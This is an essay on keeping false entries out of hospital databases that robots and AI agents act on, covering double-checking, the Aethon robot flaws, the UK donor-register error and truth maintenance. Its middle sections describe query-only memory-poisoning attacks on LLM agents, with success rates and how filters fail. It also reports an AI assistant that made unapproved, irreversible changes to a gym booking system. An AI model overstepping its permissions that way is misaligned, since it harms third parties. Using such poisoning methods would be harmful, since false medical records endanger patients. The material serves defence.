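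Later reviews don't settle whether double-checking reduces errors. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites a review by Koyama and colleagues as evidence that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, does not reduce errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that a systematic review found too little evidence either way. Most of the studies in that review didn't define independent checking or measure how well nurses adhered to it, so they can't show whether the method is ineffective or would work if people didn't skip it.

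People do skip double checks. *Opioid Room of Horrors* reports that participants in a simulation with planted errors performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check, and only 60% noticed that the name on a wristband didn't match the electronic record. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons. It also points out that a completed form doesn't prove that the second nurse checked independently, since she may only have agreed with what the first nurse told her.

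If each person misses 40% of wristband mismatches, as in the simulation, and their misses are independent, the pair will miss 16%. If the second person simply accepts the first one's answer, the pair will miss 40%, and the patient is no safer than with one nurse. Critics of double-checking add that it spreads responsibility, so each person may rely on the other to be careful, which could make the patient less safe. The nurse in San Francisco relied on a doctor and a pharmacist in much this way.

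### A procedure for the injection

R therefore needs a few checks that use different sources and can catch different errors. For P's injection, with surgery due at six, R could start these steps at four o'clock.

1. Scan the syringe and read P's wristband. Stop if the drug or the patient differs from the record, or if the dose is above 20 mg.
2. Fetch the current record. If it has expired, or any report contradicts it, hold the injection until people have resolved the matter.
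3. Ask the laboratory for the result of the crossmatch on sample 90417.
4. Ask the surgeon what her decision is on offer 58-0316 for patient 4402917, and whether R may give the drug.
5. Inject at once if the crossmatch has passed, the acceptance stands and the surgeon says yes. Otherwise hold.

R can do the first step with its own sensors. It can't sense whether a kidney is coming, so it has to ask the people who produced the facts. The laboratory staff can report the crossmatch result, and the surgeon can report her own decision, without looking at S's table.

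R should word its questions so that they don't suggest an answer. If R asks, "You've accepted the kidney for P, haven't you?", a tired surgeon may simply agree. R should instead ask, "What is your decision on this offer?" and compare her answer with the record. If she replies, "The screen says accepted", she is repeating what S shows, and R should ask what she herself decided.

R calls the surgeon last because her answer can go out of date as soon as she gives it, so R should have the drug ready before calling. On the night the crossmatch failed at four, R would have learned of the failure from the laboratory at step 3, and P would not have received the drug.

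#### If nobody answers

If the surgeon doesn't reply within ten minutes, R should call the hospital's second named contact. This person must be in touch with the surgical team, not just have access to S's screen. By five o'clock, R should ask the ward nurse to send somebody to the operating theatre. The nurse in San Francisco held back because a colleague was busy, so the hospital should program R to keep asking even when people are busy.

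If there is still no answer when staff come to take P to theatre, R should hand them the drug, labelled "not given". The surgical team can give it before they operate, once they have confirmed the kidney is usable. If nobody comes for P, there is probably no operation, and R was right not to give the injection.

With three independent "yes" reports, R would be 99.9% sure, and the formula would favour injecting without the surgeon's answer, because that would do more good than harm on average. But if R thinks there is even a 3% chance that all three reports came from one entry, the probability falls to 98.9%, just below the threshold. R can seldom rule that out from the bedside, which is a good reason to require the surgeon's answer however many softbots agree.

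A hospital can test these checks by planting errors in a simulated ward before R treats anyone. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter describes how Boeing's engineers sat behind pilots and watched them spend thousands of hours testing a cockpit. R's engineers could plant a wrong wristband, a dose in the wrong unit, a failed crossmatch, a withdrawn acceptance and a surgeon who doesn't answer the phone. They should plant only one error per trial, because with several, the first check may stop R before the others are tested.

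## Keeping false entries out of the database

R's checks before the injection protect P from one false entry on one night. But the entry stays in the database, and other robots and softbots may act on it with fewer checks, so a hospital also needs to control what gets into the database.

Suppose an intruder wants R to act as though a kidney is coming for P. If he sends R a false message, only R receives it, but if he writes "accepted" in the table of offers, S passes the entry to R, the pharmacy's softbot reserves the drug and the theatre's softbot books a room. Until somebody corrects the entry, every program that reads it gets the same false information, including programs the hospital installs next month. The intruder therefore doesn't have to be connected when R acts, or know when that will be.

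### An attack that uses only questions

*Memory poisoning* means planting false entries in a store that agents later consult. Most research on it concerns LLM agents that save past questions and answers, then retrieve the most similar ones as examples when answering a new question. If all users share this memory, anyone who asks a question may also be adding to it.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user can poison an LLM agent's memory. Their attack, MINJA, requires no access to the memory or to other users' questions. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to save misleading records, which later affect its answers to other users.

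One of the three agents that Dong and colleagues tested answers questions about health records. In one test, the attacker wanted the agent to answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. In a second, the attacker wanted it to swap one drug for another. For each of nine pairs of patients and nine pairs of drugs, the researchers mixed 15 attack questions with 50 harmless ones, then asked 30 new questions about the patient or drug being replaced.

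| Agent and attacker's aim | Attack questions that planted a false record | Later questions on which the agent followed the false records |
|---|---|---|
| Health records: swap patients | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records: swap drugs | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping: swap products (GPT-4) | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping: swap products (GPT-4o) | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| General knowledge: change the answer | 100% | 68.9% |

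The health agent's accuracy on questions about other patients and drugs hardly changed, so a hospital that tested the agent on a random sample of patients would probably find nothing wrong.

The attack works only if users share a memory and the agent saves what the attacker leads it to produce. The health agent saved every record, because users can't easily tell whether an answer about a patient is right. The shopping agent saved only tasks it had carried out correctly, but the attack still worked. That filter relied on user feedback, so it gives little protection when the user is the attacker.

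### Results with more honest records

A hospital's agent would normally have a long history of harmless questions, which can make it less likely to retrieve the false records. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate for swapping drugs fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and the rate for shopping barely changed. The researchers suggest that the rate for swapping patients fell more because questions about patients are short and similar, so the agent more often retrieves a harmless one.

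*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found a much steeper fall. It tested 50 variants of the attack on one pair of patients. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against a small Llama model. With six legitimate records already in memory, two of them about the victim, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. The Llama model still saved nearly all the false records but didn't follow them.

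This protection depended on how many records the agent retrieved for each question. When Sunil and colleagues increased the number from three to ten, the attack succeeded 38% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 27% against Llama. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes the same tradeoff more generally, in that saving and retrieving memories more readily helps agents with long tasks but also makes their memory easier to poison.

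Sunil and colleagues argue that real health systems, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack in this way. That may be true for a patient with a long history, because genuine records about the victim seem to have helped in their test. But a patient like P, whom the hospital might have admitted yesterday, may have none. The researchers also tested only one pair of patients, and their agent retrieved records by comparing spelling, while the agents in the 2025 study compared meaning. The low rates are encouraging, but a hospital shouldn't count on them.

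Another objection, raised in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), is that earlier attacks are impractical because they require either direct access to the memory or a user's login details. This is a good objection for a personal assistant with one user, but a weaker one for a hospital agent that hundreds of staff share, since an attacker could use any of their accounts.

False entries can also arrive through the tools an agent uses, such as a web search, so an attacker doesn't need to log in. One early attack of this kind worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would prevent it. But *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that entries from tools and other agents corrupted behaviour more often than entries from users. That is worrying for R, which gets its facts about P from another agent. Without a defence, the poisoned memories moved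 the agents' responses towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. The same agents completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly when their memory was not poisoned.

### Filters that judge each new entry

An obvious defence is to have software reject suspicious entries. In *MemPoison*, such a filter reduced the overall rate of corrupted behaviour to 27%. With the filter, the rate was 8% at the lowest of three levels of difficulty and 37% at the highest.

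Sunil and colleagues built a filter that gives each new record a trust score from 0 to 1 and saves only those with high scores. They tested it on 101 attack questions, using the same language model as both the agent and the judge. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 records that reached it, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rejected 69 records and saved 82, including 54 attacks. All 82 had a score of 1.0.

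With the Gemini filter, two-thirds of the records in an agent's memory would have been poisoned. Every false record would have had the highest possible score, so a later check of the scores would not have removed any of them. The filter's design also included comparing the agent's answers with known correct ones, which a hospital couldn't provide. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the filter measured the model's confidence rather than the safety of the record.

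Dong and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious questions before the agent saw them. When they told it exactly what kind of swap to look for, it caught 131 of the 135 attacks that swapped patients, but none of the attacks on the other two agents. When they told it to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of the 135, but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions. At that rate, if one question in 1,000 is an attack, staff would have to review about 680 flagged questions to find it. The paper doesn't report how many harmless questions GPT-4o flagged with the specific instruction.

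The models in these two studies are old, and newer ones may judge better. But an agent and a filter that use the same model are likely to share mistakes, just as two softbots that read the same table do.

### The flaws in Aethon's delivery robots

Hospital robots have had a more basic weakness than a poisoned memory, in the software that controls them. Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines, meals and supplies in hundreds of hospitals. A central program, the Home Base Server, directs them and communicates with lifts and staff computers. Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) describes how the company's researchers, working for a hospital, traced odd network traffic from a lift to this server and found five flaws in it.

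The most serious flaw, which scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, let someone without a password take control of the robots, because the server did not properly check who was sending commands and the robots accepted everything the server sent. An intruder could have steered a robot into people, cancelled deliveries, opened medicine drawers or watched patients through the cameras. Another flaw let an intruder create administrator accounts. Cynerio also lists access to patients' records and interference with lifts and doors, but its researchers did not try most of the dangerous actions.

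Cynerio found the flaws at a hospital that had not connected its robots to the internet. Several other hospitals had, and Cynerio was able to control their robots from its own laboratory. Cynerio informed the hospitals and reported the flaws to Aethon through CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

Neither organisation reported any injury or real attack. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* states that no known public exploits targeted the flaws, though an attack could have gone unnoticed. Cynerio sells security products to hospitals, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger, but CISA lists the same five flaws with the same severity scores.

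Aethon released version 24 of the server's software to fix the flaws and checked that every site had an active firewall. Some hospitals also needed new firmware and an operating-system update for their robots. Cynerio published its findings only after the fixes were ready, and HHS, the American health department, passed the warning on to hospitals in its alert *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* (2022).

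These flaws mainly exposed the robots to false commands, but a false fact could be harder to notice. A delivery robot that drives into a wall attracts attention at once. If an intruder used an administrator account on S's server to enter an acceptance for P, R would bring the usual drug to the right patient at a plausible time, so its behaviour would look normal.

### Protecting the table of offers

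A hospital can put several barriers between a false acceptance and R. They work best together, because an entry that passes one may fail another.

#### Separate rights to read and write

R needs to read the table of offers but not change it, so its account should have read-only access. The part of S that answers questions should also have read-only access, even if another part of S updates the table. In MINJA's tests, asking the agent a question could add a record to its memory, so anyone allowed to read could in effect also write.

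Limiting how many accounts can write to the table also makes it less likely that an intruder will steal one that can. Suppose 40 accounts can use the table, and each has a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. If all 40 can write, the chance that at least one account with write access is stolen that year is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. If only three can write, the chance is about 1.5%.

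This barrier does not stop a false entry from one of the three remaining writers. It also fails if an intruder can give himself new rights, as the Aethon flaws allowed. The server must therefore check the sender's rights for every change, and very few people should be able to grant rights.

#### Signed entries

A program signs an entry by using a secret key to calculate a code from the entry's exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. If somebody changes "check again by 04:00" to "06:00" in P's record, the old code no longer matches and R can reject the record. The provenance fields alone can't stop somebody from inventing a history for a false entry, but the signature makes this much harder.

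The signature has to cover the whole record. If it covered only the word "accepted", an intruder could copy a signed acceptance from patient Q's record into P's. Even a signature that covers the whole record doesn't show that the record is current. After the surgeon withdraws at four, an intruder could delete version 2 of the record, and version 1 would still have a valid signature. To detect this, R needs a signed statement from S of the latest version number and the time.

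A signature proves who wrote an entry, as long as the writer has kept the key secret, but it doesn't prove that the entry is true. In the Houston case, signatures would only have confirmed that the surgeon changed his patients' criteria, which he has acknowledged. Similarly, if S misreads "provisional yes" as "accepted" and signs the result, R receives a false report with a valid signature. R should therefore check the coordinator's signature on the original entry as well as S's signature on the message.

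#### Limits on what each agent may assert

A right to write can cover only some kinds of facts. The table below shows how the hospital might divide the rights for P's record.

| Writer | May enter | May not enter |
|---|---|---|
| On-call coordinator | The surgeon's answer to an offer | Crossmatch results |
| Laboratory's softbot | Results for samples that the laboratory tested | Acceptances |
| Pharmacy's softbot | Where the drug is and whether it is reserved | Acceptances or crossmatch results |
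| R | Whether it gave or held a dose | Anything about the offer |

Under these limits, an intruder who takes over the pharmacy's softbot can enter a false location for the drug, but can't add an entry for a kidney. The limits also restrict the harm an agent can do without an attacker. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, describes an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to get its user into classes. It removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. If the assistant's account could have changed only its own user's bookings, the other customer would have kept their place.

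Limits on what an agent can enter don't block false entries that fall within those limits. The laboratory's softbot must be able to report a passed crossmatch, so an intruder who controls it can report one falsely. Similarly, faulty robots in a swarm do damage by sending false reports of the kind they are supposed to send.

#### Quarantine of new entries

The hospital can also hold each new entry in a separate area until somebody approves it. Staff can read the entry there, but R can't act on it, so a single write can't immediately trigger an action. This suits an acceptance entered at 1 a.m. for surgery at 6 a.m., because R doesn't need the entry until 4 a.m.

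Quarantining a withdrawal would be dangerous. If the nurse's correction at four stayed in quarantine until five, R could still read the old acceptance at half past four. Withdrawals should therefore skip the quarantine, which fits the rule that R needs weaker evidence to withhold a dose than to give one.

Quarantine works only if the reviewer recognizes false entries. Sunil and colleagues' Gemini filter would have released 54 attacks, and a person may do no better if the false entry looks ordinary. People also stop reading when they have too much to approve. *Back to the Future*, a post from the American standards institute NIST, compares this with a known attack in which criminals send login requests until a tired user accepts one. The hospital should reserve human review for entries that could lead to an injection or something equally serious, and let ordinary software check bed numbers.

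#### Checks against other records

Before releasing an acceptance for P, software can look for the other records that a real acceptance should have.

1. Offer 58-0316 exists in the national network's system.
2. The offer names patient 4402917.
3. The surgeon in the entry was on call at 01:00.
4. Sample 90417 belongs to P and to this donor.

An invented offer would fail at the first step, and an acceptance copied from patient Q's record would fail at the second. These checks don't require anyone to judge whether the entry looks suspicious. Sunil and colleagues likewise suggest checking any instruction that redirects one patient's number to another against a reference database that nobody can alter.

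An even simpler check might have stopped the patient swaps in both studies. If a nurse asks about patient 4402917 and the agent searches for a different number, ordinary software can block the search. Swapped drugs would be harder to catch this way because one drug can have several names.

The checks fail if the other records come from the same source as the entry, or if the intruder can change them too. He could also wait until P has a real offer, then change the surgeon's "refuse" to "accepted". The offer, patient, surgeon and sample would all be genuine, and the signature would also be valid if he controlled the coordinator's account. No other record contains the surgeon's decision at that point, so only the surgeon can reveal that the entry is false, and R must still ask her before the injection.

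Honest entries will sometimes fail too, for instance when the laboratory registers a sample late. The software should then send the entry to a person with the reason for the failure. If it silently deleted the entry, P might lose a drug he needs.

### Current security guidance

OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes lists of software risks, released a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes two entries that apply directly to S and R, "Memory & Context Poisoning" and "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". The Aethon server would probably have raised concerns under the second, since it relayed commands to robots without properly checking who sent them.

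*OWASP ASI06*, a page from the security company PointGuard AI, recommends defending against memory poisoning by checking the content of each write, separating memories by user, scoring entries by their provenance, giving unverified entries less weight as they age, and having people review high-risk retrievals. Not all of this suits a hospital. Separating memories by user would protect an agent's saved conversations, but a table of organ offers is useful only if several agents can read it. Dong and colleagues also note that an attacker can get around the age weighting by planting a record just before the victim asks. On P's ward, it would discount a genuine acceptance from one o'clock more than a false one from ten past four.

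ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with international partners, covers risks from excessive privileges, poor design, unexpected behaviour and unclear accountability. In its announcement of the guidance, ASD advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks, strictly control their privileges, monitor them continuously and keep them under human oversight. Triggering an immunosuppressant injection would not be a low-risk task, though finding P's record might be.

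NIST's work concentrates on agents' identities, and its post recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. If S and the pharmacy's softbot share a key, a signature can't show which of them wrote an entry. NIST also warns against keys that last for years and give access to everything, because anyone who finds such a key can use it. Existing standards offer an alternative: OAuth 2.0 can issue narrow permissions that expire quickly, and SPIFFE gives each program a cryptographic identity. R could receive one night's permission to read P's offer, and a thief couldn't use that permission the following week.

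NIST has not yet turned this advice into a full guide. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply such standards to agents. The project would cover identification, permissions, logs of what each agent did, and the provenance of the data agents use. The paper also asked for public comments on unsolved problems, such as how to give an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. That problem is serious for a general-purpose assistant, but less so for R, because the hospital can list its few actions on the ward in advance.

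Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE summarizes them and invites more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence").

The project's initial scope also leaves gaps for a hospital. It excludes systems in which a language model only looks up documents and answers from them, which is close to what S does when a nurse asks a question. It also excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, although a transplant ward may have to exchange records with softbots at other hospitals. The hospital has to set its own terms for these outside softbots. It could require a separate key for each one, accept only facts about that softbot's own patients, and hold any entry that could lead to an injection until someone at the other hospital confirms it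 by telephone.

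## Finding and correcting errors that agents have acted on

Some false entries will get past these barriers, and agents may act on them for years before anybody notices. The people who run the database must then work out which entries are wrong, correct them and tell everyone who relied on them. The managers of Britain's organ donor register had to do this in 2010, when they discovered that a program had been misrecording people's wishes since 1999.

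### The British organ donor register

The register lists people who want to donate organs after their death. By 2010 it had about 17 million names, of which about 8 million came from a question on driving-licence forms. According to *Various scripts and briefing papers used in handling the error*, a set of documents from NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the register, 13% of the people who joined this way chose particular organs. The rest offered all of them.

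In 1999 UK Transplant, which ran the organ donor register at the time, moved it to a new computer system. The statistician Sheila Bird explains in Straight Statistics' *Please join the organ donor register* that the driving-licence form listed the organs in a different order from the other sign-up forms, and that the programmer didn't know this. Donors' choices arrived correctly from the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), but the conversion software attached some of them to the wrong organs.

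Suppose, for example, that the form lists kidneys, heart and corneas in that order, but the software reads them as kidneys, corneas and heart. Somebody who ticks the first two boxes has offered her kidneys and heart, but the register shows kidneys and corneas. The order makes no difference if she offers everything, so the error affected only people who had chosen particular organs. Counting the ticks in each record would have missed the error, because the software moved ticks without adding or removing any.

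#### Why it took ten years to find

Each false record showed a plausible choice. The donors knew what they had chosen but didn't see their records, and the hospital staff who consulted the records hadn't seen the forms.

The register's purpose had also changed. Sir Gordon Duff, who led the independent review, pointed out that the register's founders wanted it to measure the success of publicity campaigns, which required only a count of names. Bird adds that staff only began to consult it routinely about potential donors in 2004. By then the false records were five years old, and staff were using them to advise families.

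Comparing a random sample of records with the original forms could have exposed the fault much sooner. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data-protection regulator, found that 444,031 people's choices were wrong, according to Computer Weekly's *Organ donors preferences recorded inaccurately*. That is about 5.6% of the driving-licence records, so checking 100 of them at random would have had a 99.7% chance of finding at least one error. Sampling works well for a mistake that a program keeps repeating, but it would rarely catch a single wrong entry like P's. If an error affects one record in 10,000, 100 checks have only a 1% chance of finding it.

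The other check compares sources with each other. After 1999, the share of driving-licence registrants who apparently offered their hearts fell sharply compared with people who joined by other routes, and the share who offered corneas rose. Straight Statistics reports that an annual analysis would have made this obvious by 2000 or 2001. Bird says she has long opposed registers of this kind, but her figures come from a background paper to the official review. P's hospital could similarly compare the acceptances S reports with the number of transplants. If an update made S translate every "provisional yes" as "accepted", reported acceptances would jump overnight while transplants stayed the same.

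Duff wrote that, with hindsight, systematic verification "might" have prevented the error or revealed it earlier, according to Digital Health's *Software glitch muddles donor wishes*. In his statement to Parliament, *Independent Review of the NHS Organ Donor Register* (2010), the health secretary, Lansley, presented this more firmly, as a conclusion that the error was avoidable.

The donors found the error when NHS Blood and Transplant was extending its system of thank-you letters, which also asked people to check their choices. Many replied that the details were wrong. BBC News' *Organ donation errors 'avoidable'* dates the discovery to 2009, but the Information Commissioner dates it to March 2010. Both dates fit NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report and Accounts 2009/10* (2010), which describes work on the letters from late 2009, followed by an unusual number of queries that staff traced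 to the driving-licence data.

#### Quarantine and correction

NHS Blood and Transplant stopped using the doubtful records before it had corrected them. It suspended the use of affected preferences in conversations with donors' families and held back new registrations from the DVLA. Its letter to the coordinators who speak to those families shows that it had restricted the information available to them since early March without explaining why. It wanted to understand the problem and tell the affected families first, but the press published the story before it could reach them.

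A hospital can restrict a robot's information in the same way, without the awkwardness. If the database marks P's offer "under investigation", R can stop relying on it at once, and nobody has to tell R why.

A spokesperson said in Digital Health's *Inquiry into transplant database errors* (2010) that the software had made the same mistake every time, so staff could identify the affected records and reverse many of the changes with another program. For the remaining records, the original choice was unclear. Bird suspects that some of these belonged to people who had ticked both "all organs" and some individual organs, a contradiction that reordering cannot resolve.

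NHS Blood and Transplant wrote to the people whose choices were unclear. The letter showed each person's recorded choices and asked for a reply even if the choices were correct, so staff could tell confirmation from a failure to reply. But a hurried reader might agree with the recorded choices without checking them. A blank form would have been a stronger check, though perhaps fewer people would have returned it.

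Published counts of the affected records range from 444,031 to nearly a million. The highest count comes from the Department of Health's announcement of the review, *Reassurances offered to organ donors* (COI News Distribution Service, 2010).

| Records | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 992,424 | COI News Distribution Service, October 2010 | Records "potentially" affected |
| 812,000 | NHS Blood and Transplant, 11 April 2010 | 444,000 to correct by program and 368,000 to settle by letter |
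| 800,000 | NHS Blood and Transplant, 26 April 2010 | 500,000 corrected by program and about 300,000 to settle by letter |
| 444,031 | Computer Weekly, from the Information Commissioner | Records found to be wrong |

The highest figure is close to 13% of 8 million, or 1.04 million, so it probably includes nearly everyone who chose particular organs on a driving-licence form. The two April figures differ mainly in how many records staff thought they could correct without a letter. The later one matches the annual report, which puts 62% of about 800,000 records in the automatic group. The Commissioner's figure matches the earlier estimate for that group and leaves out the unclear records. Together, these figures suggest that about 800,000 records were suspect and at least 444,000 were wrong.

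#### The 25 families

Some of the people with false records had died and become donors. The Independent's *An eye for a heart* repeated a newspaper report that there were 45 such donors and that just under half of the donations were thought to have followed faulty data. That fits the 21 cases in early coverage. After NHS Blood and Transplant had reviewed all the records, the number of cases was 25.

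According to the official account, a coordinator told the family of each of these donors that their relative wanted to donate a certain organ. The family agreed in writing, but the donor hadn't ticked that organ on the form. BBC News described this less carefully, reporting that surgeons had removed "the wrong organs". NHS Blood and Transplant told its staff that, according to its lawyers, the families' consent was still valid.

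Some of the donors may also have had no objection to giving the organ. An unticked box can mean "no", or that the person had no view. Reading every unticked box as a refusal relies on the closed-world assumption, which the form may not justify. The families still had good reason to be upset, because they might have decided differently if they had known what the form said.

Correcting the register did not help the donors' families, so NHS Blood and Transplant contacted each family separately. Its telephone script set out what the donor had chosen, what the register had recorded and which organs the donor had given. It then sent a letter and offered counselling.

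The same fault probably also prevented some transplants. If a donor had offered his heart and the register omitted it, staff might have told the family that he didn't want to give it. Bird estimates that about 150 donors over ten years had corrupted records, and that this may have prevented around 40 transplants. She calls her calculations very approximate. With the newspaper's figure of 45 donors, her method would give about 12 lost transplants. According to Straight Statistics, nobody contacted these families. The patients who missed an organ also had no way to know. If S wrongly reported that the hospital had refused a kidney for P, P would go on waiting, and there would be no injury to prompt an investigation.

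#### The error of 2017

Duff recommended regularly checking samples of records against source documents, asking the same questions on all sign-up forms, and eventually creating a new register. ITPro's *Over 400,000 organ donation details stored incorrectly* reports that the Information Commissioner also had NHS Blood and Transplant sign an undertaking.

A similar error was already starting in 2010, when doctors' surgeries in England began to use another system, Open Exeter, which could also pass organ choices to the register. If a person ticked all six individual boxes, Open Exeter sent the register "all organs and tissues", which also covers the small bowel, other tissues and any organ that surgeons learn to transplant in future. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Clinical Governance Report* (2017) records that the register's staff learned of the fault in February 2017, about seven years later.

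This time the error was in a system run by another organisation, NHS Digital, and the register stored exactly what it had received. Comparing the register with the incoming messages would have found no errors, so staff had to compare it with what people had ticked.

### Kidney waiting times in the United States

A database can also pass a comparison with the original documents when every entry is accurate but the rule for using the entries is wrong, as happened with kidney waiting times in the United States.

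Adults there can start accumulating waiting time when they begin dialysis or when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres a minute or less. Laboratories estimate this function from blood creatinine, age and sex. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

Suppose the formula gives 18 before this adjustment. A patient who isn't Black qualifies at once, but a Black patient with the same blood result gets 18 × 1.159, or 20.9, and has to wait until the unadjusted figure falls to about 17.3. If she loses 1.5 points of kidney function a year, her unadjusted figure takes about 22 months to fall from 20, where a patient who isn't Black would qualify, to 17.3. Her record is correct throughout, in that it contains the right creatinine result and the right answer to the formula.

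The race adjustment came from studies in which Black participants had, on average, better kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine level. Its defenders could argue that it made the average estimate more accurate, and a 2021 formula that omits race does slightly underestimate Black patients' kidney function on average. Critics replied that race is a crude social category, and that an average difference between groups is a poor reason to delay an individual's treatment. The national transplant network has banned race-based estimates since July 2022.

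That ban applied only to new calculations, so it did not restore the waiting time that people already on the list had lost. In December 2022 the network's board voted to restore it. From January 2023, hospitals had a year to tell their patients about the change, look for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral formula, and apply to correct those candidates' waiting times. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 candidates had gained credit for an average of two more years of waiting.

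The correction depended on old laboratory results, because a hospital could recalculate the score only if it had kept the creatinine value and not just the word "ineligible". It also came too late for anyone who had died on the waiting list. Waiting time determines patients' relative priority, so giving one patient extra time can move another down. A robot or softbot that had stored an old ranking would therefore need to discard the whole ranking.

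Some patients have sued. *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reported in February that a federal judge in Georgia had refused to dismiss one case. A Black veteran alleges that UNOS, the organisation that has long run the organ donor network, delayed his transplant by artificially inflating his kidney scores. He is suing under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The ruling doesn't decide whether his allegations are true.

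### Software that remembers its reasons

In both cases, staff had to work out which conclusions depended on the faulty part. Software can record these dependencies as it draws conclusions. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), Jon Doyle described a program that stores the reasons for each belief, so that when a reason fails, the program withdraws everything that depended on it.

Each belief has a label, "in" or "out". "In" means the program has a valid reason for the belief, and "out" means it has none, which is different from knowing the belief is false. A reason consists of two lists of beliefs, and it is valid if every belief on the first is in and every belief on the second is out. The second list lets the program hold a belief by default until something counts against it.

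Suppose R works on a ward without the checks that would have protected P. It gives the injection at half past four and receives the news of the surgeon's withdrawal ten minutes later.

| Belief | Reason | At 04:31 | At 04:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The surgeon accepted the kidney at 01:00 | Version 1 of the record | In | In |
| B. The surgeon has withdrawn | Version 2 of the record | Out | In |
| C. A kidney is coming for P | A is in and B is out | In | Out |
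| D. R ought to give P the drug | C is in | In | Out |
| E. The theatre should be ready at six | C is in | In | Out |
| F. R gave P 20 mg at 04:30 | R's log of its own actions | In | In |
| G. P has had the drug, but R has no reason to expect a kidney | F is in and C is out | Out | In |

When version 2 arrives, B comes in. C then loses its reason and goes out, followed by D and E. A stays in because the surgeon did accept at one o'clock. R doesn't have to search through a list of consequences by hand.

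F also stays in, because withdrawing a belief does not remove the drug from P's body. The withdrawal brings in G, which should make R call a doctor immediately. Staff can then watch P for an allergic reaction and decide what to do about his other medicines. They must also keep a permanent record of the dose, because the dose may make the drug riskier for him at a later transplant.

The formal proof in the intensive-care example assumed that robots do their duty, so that "R ought to give the drug" leads to "R gives the drug". A programmer who followed the proof could easily make R store the injection as a consequence of D. R would then delete the record of the injection when D went out, and the next doctor would see a patient who had apparently never had the drug. The record of an action therefore needs its own evidence, such as a log entry or an empty syringe.

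Doyle's program also has to avoid circular reasons, as when S bases its belief about the kidney on an entry that the pharmacy's softbot copied from S. A program that kept any belief with at least one reason would keep both the belief and the entry after the surgeon withdrew the original claim. Doyle therefore required a chain of reasons that ends outside the circle. A single program can check this, but two separate softbots can't unless they pass along the original record number with the claim.

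When beliefs contradict each other, the program traces their stored reasons back to the assumptions behind them and withdraws one of those assumptions. Otherwise, R could prove any statement from the contradiction. However, the program may withdraw the wrong assumption. If the laboratory reports a failed crossmatch and S still reports that a kidney is coming, the cause might be an error in S's translation, a late update or a mislabelled sample, and the stored reasons don't show which.

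The same method would have helped with the larger corrections. If each entry in the donor register had listed the conversion program among its reasons, marking that program as untrusted would have flagged every affected record at once. In the American case, the formula could have been withdrawn while the creatinine results were kept for a new calculation. But the method only follows reasons that somebody has stored, and a programmer who never thought of the order of the boxes as an assumption would not have listed it.

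If R's planner is an LLM and has summarised the night as "P is having a transplant at six", that summary may remain after the record changes, and the model has no reliable list of the facts it based the summary on. Ordinary software should keep that list outside the model and give the model a fresh set of current facts before each decision.

### Who answers for the harm

If P has a severe allergic reaction, four parties could be responsible: whoever wrote the entry, the database operator, the maker of S and the maker of R. Which of them must pay depends on where the error arose and on the country's law.

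The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to change their laws. A robot sold in November 2026 stays under the previous directive, from 1985, even if it injures somebody years later.

Under both directives, a maker can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. The new one explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs inside a machine or over a network, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. S and R are therefore both products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider how it interacts with other products that its users could be expected to connect to it.

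Information is not a product under the new directive. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly under the old one in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A false row probably does not make the table of offers a defective product either, but a program that turns a correct row into a false message is one.

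The directive does cover some data through what it calls a "related service", a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Its preamble gives the example of live traffic data for a navigation system. R's maker could therefore be liable for a faulty feed of organ offers if it supplied the feed or agreed to the connection. The argument for liability is much weaker if the hospital connected R to its own database without the maker's consent.

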